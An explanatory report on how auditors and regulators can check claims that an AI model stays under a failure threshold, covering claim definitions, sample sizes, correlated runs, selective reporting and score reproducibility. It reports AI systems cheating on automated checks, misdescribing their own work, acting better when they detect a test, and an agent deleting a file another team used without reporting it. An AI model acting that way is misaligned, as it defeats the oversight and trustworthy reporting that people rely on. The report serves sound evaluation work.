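# Checking claims that an AI model meets a safety threshold: what auditors and regulators need

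## What an alignment claim says and what it means to check one

An alignment claim is a statement that an AI model behaves as its developer or operator intends, in a stated respect and to a stated degree. Many such claims include a threshold, usually a maximum failure rate. For example, a developer might claim that a model departs from its instructions in less than a given percentage of tasks, or reveals private data in less than a given percentage of conversations. Developers make these claims to their customers, and the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy the models pass them on to patients, clients and supervisors. Few of those people can see the evidence, so they depend on an outside auditor or a regulator to check the claim. The methods for such checks are still new. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*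 that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

A hospital might buy an AI medication assistant that reads patients' records, takes instructions from doctors and nurses, places medication orders and writes a short account of what it did. Its maker might claim that in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, the assistant acts against a clinician's instruction or misreports what it did.

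The hospital is invented, but companies do make such claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for clinicians, advertised an error rate below 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated the company for deceptive advertising and reached a settlement, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*.

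Nobody could test the medication claim until the maker specified six things: the behaviour that counts as a failure, the range of situations, the rate, the confidence level, the exact system, and the period for which the claim holds. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, breaks empirical claims about AI down in much the same way, into the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded, and the period. A threshold claim also needs a number and a confidence level because it is about a quantity.

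### The six parts of a checkable claim

Suppose a nurse tells the assistant to hold a patient's blood thinner before surgery. The assistant does so, but it also cancels the evening dose of a different drug and reports only the change to the blood thinner. Everything in its report is true, so the session passes if the maker counts only false statements as misreporting. Reynolds gives a hypothetical legal example of a check with the same flaw. Lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's draft memos, but the application also leaves out a controlling precedent on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't look for omissions. As a result, a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though the 99% figure is correct.

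The Pieces dispute was about definitions of this sort. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists two of the advertised figures, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The company uses "hallucination" to mean an incorrect or misleading output. The two thresholds are equal, and without definitions a hospital could not tell whether critical errors were a subset of severe ones, or what kinds of error fell outside both. The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate". The company denied any wrongdoing and replied that no industry-wide classification of such errors exists. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason for a company to publish its own classification. The settlement imposed no fine, but it requires Pieces to disclose for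 five years what any advertised metric means and how the company calculates it.

Government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, give similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to define what they measure precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what anyone may claim from the result, and to measure the components of a compound property separately. On that advice, the maker's sentence should be two claims, one about disobedience and one about misreporting, because a single total could hide a rise in misreporting behind a fall in disobedience. The guidance doesn't address the hospital's problem, however, because it mostly concerns tests of what a model can do and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a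 certain way.

The range of situations a claim covers matters as much as the definition, because a detector can be excellent on one kind of text and close to chance on another. Workado, a US company, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a complaint that independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%, and that the company had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing.

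In the hospital the same thing can happen through averaging, because the same assistant's overall failure rate depends on the mix of sessions. Say the assistant fails in 1 of 10,000 routine sessions and in 1 of 100 complicated ones, where several doctors have left conflicting orders. If 95% of the maker's test sessions are routine, the overall failure rate is about 0.6 in 1,000 and the claim is true. On a ward where a fifth of sessions are complicated, the rate is about 2 in 1,000, twice the limit. In intensive care, where nearly all sessions might be complicated, it approaches 10 in 1,000.

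A rate also needs a unit, such as actions or sessions. If a session contains forty actions and errors are independent, an assistant that goes wrong in 1 of 1,000 actions will go wrong at least once in about 39 of 1,000 sessions. A brochure that omits the word "sessions" therefore leaves the claimed rate ambiguous by a factor of roughly forty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists this kind of mistake, conflating different notions of performance, among the common faults of benchmark reports. It also lists failure to quantify uncertainty, which the confidence level addresses.

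If the maker ran 500 test sessions and saw no failures, it can truthfully report "no failures in testing." But an assistant that fails on average once in every 500 sessions, twice the advertised limit, would also get through 500 sessions without a failure about 37% of the time (0.998^500). A confidence level limits the chance of passing by luck. At 95% confidence, a properly designed test would pass a system whose true failure rate is at or over the limit no more than one time in twenty.

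The claim also has to define "the assistant", which consists of a model version, a set of written instructions (the prompt), the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to the prompt, tools or safeguards while the model stays the same. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models can change how often the system fails. For example, the maker might have tested an assistant that only drafted orders for a pharmacist to approve, then sold the hospital one that places orders itself. The paper also warns of audits that examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier variant.

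Reynolds recounts a related mistake by sellers of legal research tools. They advertised whole products as free of hallucinations because one component, the database, was authoritative. Magesh and colleagues tested two of the leading tools in a study published in 2025 and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

As for the period, Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Reynolds points out that a result for one build of a model doesn't apply to a later build just because the product has kept its name. The remedy is to test on later cases or to declare beforehand which changes will trigger a new test.

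Filled in, the maker's claim might look like this.

| Part | As advertised | In a form an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Acts against an instruction or misreports what it did | Two separate counts: (a) doing something a clinician forbade or omitting something a clinician ordered; (b) any false or missing item in the account |
| Situations | Not stated | Adult inpatients on general wards, in the mix found in last year's records |
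| Rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions for each count, a session running from login to logout |
| Confidence | Not stated | 95% |
| System | "The assistant" | Named model build, prompt, ordering tools and pharmacist alert, all as installed |
| Period | Not stated | Six months, or until any listed component changes |

Writing the parts out also makes it easier to spot claims assembled from two studies. Suppose the maker finds a misreport in 1 of 100 accounts, and a separate study finds that nurses catch 95% of errors in such accounts and miss the other 5%. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.05 gives 0.5 in 1,000, well within the limit. This calculation is valid only if nurses catch this assistant's errors as often as they caught those in the study. If the assistant's errors are mostly omissions, and nurses notice only 60% of omissions, the result is closer to 4 in 1,000.

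In Reynolds's general form, P(Z | B) is the sum, over all possible drafts, of P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), where B is a system's benchmark result, D is the state of its draft and Z is the outcome after human review. A typical study of reviewers supplies P(Z | D), which leaves out B. Substituting it for P(Z | D, B) works if the benchmark result carries no further information about the reviewers' success once the draft is known. That could easily be false, since better systems may make more fluent mistakes, and reviewers may trust fluent text. The combined figure can then be wrong even if the benchmark study and the reviewer study are both sound.

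### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

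In the hospital example, an evaluation runs several thousand scripted sessions and counts the failures. Verification confirms that the count in the maker's brochure matches its test logs. An auditor would probably do both, and would also ask who wrote the scripts, whether anyone discarded an unfavourable run, and whether the installed build is the one that was tested. The auditor would then sign a conclusion for people who will never see the logs.

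Assurance is the justified confidence that such a conclusion gives those people. Financial auditors have graded it for decades, both for accounts and for other subjects such as sustainability reports and compliance with the law. The international standard for this other work is ISAE 3000, and AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017) is an Australian edition of it. Its central idea is "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the statement under examination is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the maker has stated the assistant's failure rate correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, typically examines fewer items and may rely more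 on questioning staff. The auditor then gives a weaker conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

A hospital manager could easily read those two conclusions as equivalent. When the IAASB, the board that sets the international standard, sought comments on a draft, some commenters found the definitions behind the conclusions too subtly different (*ISAE 3000 Basis for Conclusions*, 2013). Some suggested labels such as "high" and "moderate". The board declined, saying that neither it nor practising auditors could state precise levels of assurance across such varied subjects.

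A confidence level covers only the risk of an unlucky sample, while engagement risk also covers faulty logs, unrepresentative scripts, a substituted model and a dishonest client. Reasonable assurance is therefore different from 95% confidence, though the two are easy to confuse in AI, where the claim itself contains a percentage. An auditor who had no way to check where the data came from could be unable to offer more than limited assurance, even with a statistically sound result at 99% confidence. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, as AUASB acknowledges, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues have adapted this grading to AI in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

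### Why a reproducible result may not satisfy a regulator

Researchers check one another's results by reproducing them, which means getting the same result again from the same model, data and method. A result that nobody can reproduce deserves little trust. A regulator needs more than reproducibility, largely because of who is harmed by a mistake. If a published failure rate is wrong, other researchers lose time and the authors lose some standing, whereas an error in the hospital's figure can lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. According to AUASB, the worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion for the people relying on it, the more assurance they need for it to be meaningful.

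A researcher repeating an experiment keeps the original test so that the results can be compared. An auditor who did only that would be letting the developer choose how its own model is tested. Under AUASB's standard, the auditor determines the nature, timing and extent of the procedures, and Brundage and colleagues likewise want AI auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating ones the company has picked. Researchers and regulators are also interested in different things. A paper on how language models handle conflicting instructions is more valuable the more models it holds for, and its findings about a particular frozen model remain true of that model indefinitely. The regulator has to decide about one product on certain wards, and needs to know when the answer will stop being valid.

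Responsibility also differs between research papers, audit reports and company claims. Researchers who publish a mistaken paper owe their readers a correction. A named person answers for an audit report under professional rules on independence and competence, while the company answers for the claim. For example, the FTC's final order allows Workado to advertise the effectiveness of its detection products only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Each breach of such an order can cost a company up to $53,088.

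Now suppose the maker publishes 5,000 test prompts, and ten laboratories run them on the same build and all find no failures. The result is reproducible, but the regulator may still learn little from it. The prompts might not resemble real use in any of the hospital's wards, or the maker might have trained the assistant on them. The assistant might also be able to tell a test from real use (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave better when tested. All ten laboratories would then reproduce the same misleading result. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from what was measured to what is claimed. Repeating the test in ten laboratories fixes only the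 first problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. It requires evaluations to show internal validity and external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) as well as reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that a model which hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model which never had it, so no amount of observed behaviour can prove the property absent. The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how often models do this. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, well-specified properties of moderate consequence. A failure rate over defined sessions is closer to that kind of claim than "the assistant has no hidden aims". Their argument applies more strongly to the half of the maker's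 claim about misreporting, because a system that conceals what it did may also conceal it from the people counting failures.

The opposite case, a sound audit that the public cannot reproduce, is normal. The auditor of the medication assistant would want to examine real patient records, the maker's internal logs and perhaps the model's internals, none of which should be posted online. The test questions may also have to stay private, since a developer can train a model on published ones, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports, with the full version going to the company's board and in some cases to regulators.

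With this kind of secrecy, the public has to trust the auditor, and auditors can be careless or too close to their clients. As a partial remedy in accounting, AUASB requires a file complete enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the procedures, the evidence and the reasons for the conclusion. A second auditor who can also get access to the same build, records and private questions can repeat the tests, and the claim then no longer counts as fragile merely because the public can't repeat them. The hospital would have to write that access into its contract with the maker before the first audit begins.

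## How many tests a stated threshold requires

The maker's claim is now specific enough to test. It states, at 95% confidence, that each of the two kinds of failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. The auditor has to decide how many sessions to run and how many failures to tolerate. If the sessions are independent of one another, the auditor can calculate both numbers with elementary probability. In practice they often aren't independent, and the auditor then needs many more sessions.

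### The zero-failure rule

If the true failure rate is p, a single session goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent sessions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants this probability to be at most 0.05 when p equals the limit. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

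For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact requirement is 2,995 sessions without a failure. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check each session against the patient's record, that is about 500 hours of work. Supporting the rate Pieces Technologies advertised, below 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 summaries without the error in question.

The formula also works in reverse. If n independent tests show no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound (the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at that level of confidence) is about 3/n. For small n, the exact expression is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the bounds are loose. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would measure its own ability, and the model used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that ruled this out, it used the engine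 in none of five. Showing that a change has an effect takes far fewer tests than showing that a rate is low. These five games were enough to show that the definition made a difference, but at 95% confidence they are still compatible with the model using the engine in up to 45% of games.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov, a news site about US federal agencies. The usual standard error is useless when a test finds no failures. Its formula is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed failure rate and n is the number of sessions, so it is zero whether the auditor ran five sessions or 5,000. The auditor should report the exact bound instead.

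A zero-failure plan requires the fewest sessions, but it often fails a developer whose claim is true. An assistant that fails in 1 of 2,000 sessions, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 sessions without a failure. Even an assistant with a tenth of the permitted failure rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. The auditor can make the test fairer by allowing some failures and running more sessions. Each plan below gives an assistant exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing.

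| Failures allowed | Sessions needed (approx.) | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% | over 99% |
| 17 | 25,500 | 90% | over 99% |

A developer whose product is twice as good as required must pay for more than eight times as many sessions to be reasonably sure of passing. Improving the product is often cheaper, which is a point in favour of strict plans.

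The hospital's claim covers two kinds of failure, which makes a zero-failure plan even harder to pass. The auditor can use the same 2,995 sessions to test for both, because an assistant that exceeds the limit for either kind still has at most a 5% chance of showing no failures of that kind. But if the two kinds occur independently, an assistant at half the limit for both would pass only about one time in twenty.

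### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Writing 2,995 different hospital scenarios is slow, so the maker might write 100 and run each one 30 times. Language models usually produce their output with some randomness, so the runs of a scenario will differ, but their results will tend to be similar. If the assistant misreads a certain pattern of conflicting orders, it will probably do so in many of the 30 runs. If it handles the pattern well, the other 29 runs add little to what the first showed.

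Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Suppose each scenario is run m times, and the results of any two runs of the same scenario have correlation r. If a single result has variance v, the total over m runs has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv, which is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance for independent runs. This factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the equivalent number of independent tests. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the maker's 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 769 independent tests. If none of the runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.4%, four times the limit.

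More repeats won't close the gap, because as m grows, the number of equivalent tests approaches the number of scenarios divided by r, which here is 100/0.1, or 1,000. With a correlation of 0.1, the maker needs at least 300 scenarios, however many times it runs each one. The most efficient plan is to run thousands of different scenarios once each.

The auditor most wants the correction when no run fails, but the results then contain no information about r, because every scenario looks the same. The auditor has to take r from earlier builds or similar products, or assume the worst case, r = 1. In that case, the 100 scenarios count as 100 tests and the bound is about 3%. The correction is also only approximate when no run fails, because its formula describes the variance of an average.

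NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions), according to Executive Gov. For benchmark accuracy, repeating the questions helps a great deal, because the only uncertainty is how the model will respond to them next time. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions is also a source of error. The hospital cares about generalized accuracy, since its patients won't match the maker's 100 scripts.

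NIST proposes estimating r with generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the log-odds of failure in a scenario equal an overall average plus a random amount specific to that scenario. Fitting the model to the results estimates how hard each scenario is and how much of the variation comes from differences between scenarios rather than randomness between runs. This is better than guessing r, provided there are enough failures to fit. With only two or three failures in several thousand runs, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the differences between scenarios. That shape is typically a bell curve, which could badly understate a rare scenario in which the assistant nearly always fails.

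Agents that work together create another kind of dependence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even if the correlation between agents were only 0.1, testing all 256 would give about as much information as testing ten independent agents. If several copies of the medication assistant share notes about a ward, the auditor should treat the group as one unit and test many separate groups.

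### Reading a published failure rate

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Some of the tasks resemble the hospital's. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

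The tracker's front page defines the 0.8% as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, but it doesn't give the number of runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and one cheat would give exactly 0.8% while two would give 1.6%. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, so there were probably more than 125 runs, with several variants of some scenarios.

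Faisal gives one confidence interval, which still allows a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra's result would then be equivalent to about one cheat in 140 runs, which puts the upper bound between 3% and 4%. That could support a claim that the model cheats in fewer than 4% of runs on tasks like these, but not a limit of 1%, let alone 1 in 1,000. The tracker is more reliable for distinguishing models with very different cheating rates, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

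"Tasks like these" is a significant restriction because failures can cluster in a few environments. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice ran an unfinished benchmark on two models that are tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%, but nearly all of Fable's cheating came from two environments. Without those two, the benchmark would have found almost no cheating by Fable. The work took a couple of days, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative. In a later amendment to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI acknowledges the general point that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

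Publishing the counts behind a result makes it much easier to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models for cheating in cybersecurity exercises, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the result for GPT-5.4 as 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. Anyone can use these counts to calculate a 95% interval of about 11% to 17.5% if the runs were independent, or a wider one if they were clustered.

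UK AISI used a language model to read the runs and flag cheating, and it calls its figures lower-bound estimates because this monitor may miss some cases. An auditor can allow for missed cases by running more sessions. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, a clean test needs about 3/(ps) sessions. With a grader that catches 80%, the hospital's test needs 3,744 sessions instead of 2,995. This assumes that the grader misses failures at random. A well-written false account is probably harder to catch than a clumsy one, so s should be measured on failures of the same kind as those in the claim.

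False alarms hurt the developer. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good sessions, a perfect assistant has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 sessions without a flag. A pharmacist should therefore review every flagged session, using a written rule for when to overturn the grader. The reviewer should read each session closely. While skimming flagged runs, peralice first blamed the flags on bugs in the grader, but found on closer inspection that Fable had misdescribed its own solutions.

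### Repeated tests and selective reporting

All these calculations assume that the auditor sees the results of every test. An assistant that fails in exactly 1 of 1,000 sessions has a 5% chance of passing a single zero-failure test. If its maker can run the test 14 times with new sessions and submit only the best result, the chance rises to 51% without anyone falsifying data. An honest maker whose product fails at half the limit would need between four and five attempts on average to pass, so it also has a strong incentive to repeat the test, and its final report would look the same.

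Smaller departures from the test plan also matter. Suppose the maker plans 2,995 sessions, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740 because the table above allows one failure at that number. Each plan alone has a 5% error rate, but choosing between them after seeing the results raises it to 7.6%. Or suppose the test produces three failures and the maker reclassifies them as faults in the test software. The upper bound on the failure rate drops from about 2.6 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The failures may have been software faults, but someone with no stake in the answer should decide, under a rule set before the results were known.

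Preregistration is the usual remedy. Before the first session, the maker files a dated plan with the auditor, specifying the exact build, how many sessions there will be, how the auditor will select them, what counts as a failure, how many failures are allowed, and when a session may be thrown out. The plan also sets out what happens if the product fails the test. For example, the maker might have to change the product before a second attempt, or the second test might have to meet a stricter standard. If the auditor wants to check results partway through, the plan can divide the 5% error allowance among the checks. The report then covers every run the plan called for, including abandoned ones.

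Registering a test plan can't prove that the maker didn't run the tests privately first. Private runs do a lot of harm if the audit uses the same sessions, but little if the auditor draws new ones after the plan is fixed, since good luck doesn't carry over to a new random sample. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and says it publishes every result. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports a similar arrangement at NIST, which announced in July 2026 that it would test models on data their developers cannot see. Hidden data prevents training on the answers, but a developer who could submit twenty slightly different builds and advertise the best score would still benefit from luck, so the published result has to include the number of attempts.

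### Rates too low to test

With enough effort, an auditor can test a limit of 1 in 1,000, but for the worst harms a hospital might want a limit closer to 1 in a million, which requires about 3 million sessions without a failure. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 500,000 hours. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with systems whose failure could crash an aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not feasibly establish the reliability such systems need. By the zero-failure rule, a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

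Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this still required too much testing. The other was to run several separately written programs and decide the output by vote. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the programs failed independently, but no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. The same objection applies when a developer uses a second language model to check the first and multiplies their error rates.

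Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by calculating how likely a clean record is to continue. If an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after n clean sessions the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. So 2,995 clean sessions give roughly even odds that the next 2,995 will also be clean, and a hospital group with a million sessions a year will soon exceed that number.

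An auditor usually starts with some opinion about the failure rate. Bayesian statistics combines earlier evidence, expressed as a probability for each possible failure rate, with the new results. But few people can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and the choice can decide the outcome. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian methods, which require the auditor to state only a single belief, such as 90% confidence before the test that the assistant fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. This distribution puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where an assistant that exceeds the limit is hardest to detect.

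After n clean sessions, the probability that the assistant meets the limit is then 0.9 × 0.9999^n divided by (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n). It reaches 95% after 830 sessions, far fewer than 2,995. But an auditor whose earlier confidence was only 50% would need 3,270, so the result depends mostly on the basis for the 90%. For conventional software, that figure can rest partly on the design and on mathematical proofs about the code. Much less evidence of this kind is available for a language model. The best evidence may be the record of an earlier build, which helps only to the extent that the new one behaves the same way. Someone other than the maker should set the earlier confidence figure before the test.

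The method also doesn't remove the limit that Butler and Finelli described. To show that a model fails at most once in a billion sessions, an auditor who starts with 90% confidence that the rate is ten times lower still needs 830 million sessions without a failure. At such low rates, the auditor needs nearly all of the confidence before testing starts.

The other response is to get more information out of each test. A query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a harmful answer on any given try its elicitation probability. Two models that gave no harmful answers in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, which show how close each model came to failing.

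The method uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to estimate how much more dangerous the worst query will be in a larger set. It converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, implies that under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In effect, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

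For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries in a test have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying 6.91 by 0.75 gives 5.18, and multiplying again gives 3.89. The forecast elicitation probability of the worst query is then about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000, even if no query in the test produced a harmful answer.

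To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions for dangerous substances, then used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

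The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and the experiments guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool. The attackers in these experiments also didn't adapt to the model's answers. In real use, queries can shift as wards change and users learn, and the assumption fails altogether if the model can distinguish a test from real use. The ten highest scores can also miss a rare kind of query that didn't come up in the test. Testing the medication assistant would also take far more computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a specific harmful answer in a single pass through the model. A long session with many tool calls can go wrong in many ways, so the auditor would have to run the same session thousands of times to estimate one small elicitation probability.

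Even when its assumptions hold, the forecast doesn't come with a confidence level, unlike a bound from 2,995 clean sessions. An auditor could reasonably use it to reject a claim or to decide which scenarios deserve more runs, but shouldn't use it to accept that a model meets a threshold. Real use provides many more sessions, but any harm in them has already happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), for example, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of two kinds of misconduct at rates of about 2% each.

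## Whether a safety score can be repeated and what it measures

The sample sizes above assume that each session is correctly recorded as a success or a failure, and that the failures counted are the ones the claim is about. Researchers who repeat or closely examine published evaluations often find that one of these assumptions is wrong.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which should make it give the same text every time it gets the same prompt, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that the text can still vary. The company gave an open model from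 the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, and eight gave it as New York City.

The differences come from rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers matched. In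 a speed test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for a similar mode in the serving software SGLang.

Changing the hardware can also change a safety score. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that handle images as well as text, reports that scores computed on two graphics processors agreed within 0.05 in only 37% to 41% of cases, although the prediction was at least 95%.

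Exact repeatability would help an auditor confirm that a session in the maker's log came from the build under test. It wouldn't improve the estimate of the failure rate, because identical runs count as one test. If the hospital's server runs normally, a test in the repeatable mode also leaves out variation that patients will be exposed to. This variation can be large at higher temperatures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five runs of one safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) on the same model at temperature 0.7. The results differed enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on a lucky run.

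### How the test setup moves a score

Before testing a model, an evaluator has to choose the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the temperature and the scoring method. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three small open models under up to 48 combinations of these choices. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the models appeared under some combination. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, up to 48% of the combinations reversed the majority verdict on which of two models was better. With the scoring method fixed, the figure was still 36%. The models were similar in size, and rankings of models that differ more are probably more stable.

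Li and colleagues also tested one model on nominally the same tests in three popular software packages. The scores differed by about 22 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 23 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages scored different things. For example, one compared the probabilities the model gave to complete answers, while another compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D.

The repeatability of a threshold claim depends on how often two evaluators would reach different verdicts. If a model falls under its limit in a share p of reasonable test setups, two setups chosen at random will give different verdicts with probability of about 2p(1 − p). If the model passes in 70% of setups, an honest developer and an honest auditor who choose independently will disagree 42% of the time. A developer who tries several setups before choosing one will almost always find one that the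 model passes.

Scoring rules matter most for agents, which take many steps that an evaluator can count in different ways. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored archived results under different rules, without running any model again. Scores moved by no more than one point on short coding and science questions, but by 16.9 points on τ-bench, a test of tool use, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. One rule was based on the final state of a database and others on the agent's tool calls. In the hospital, an assistant that wrongly cancels a drug and reinstates it an hour later would pass if scored on the final state, but could fail if scored on its tool calls.

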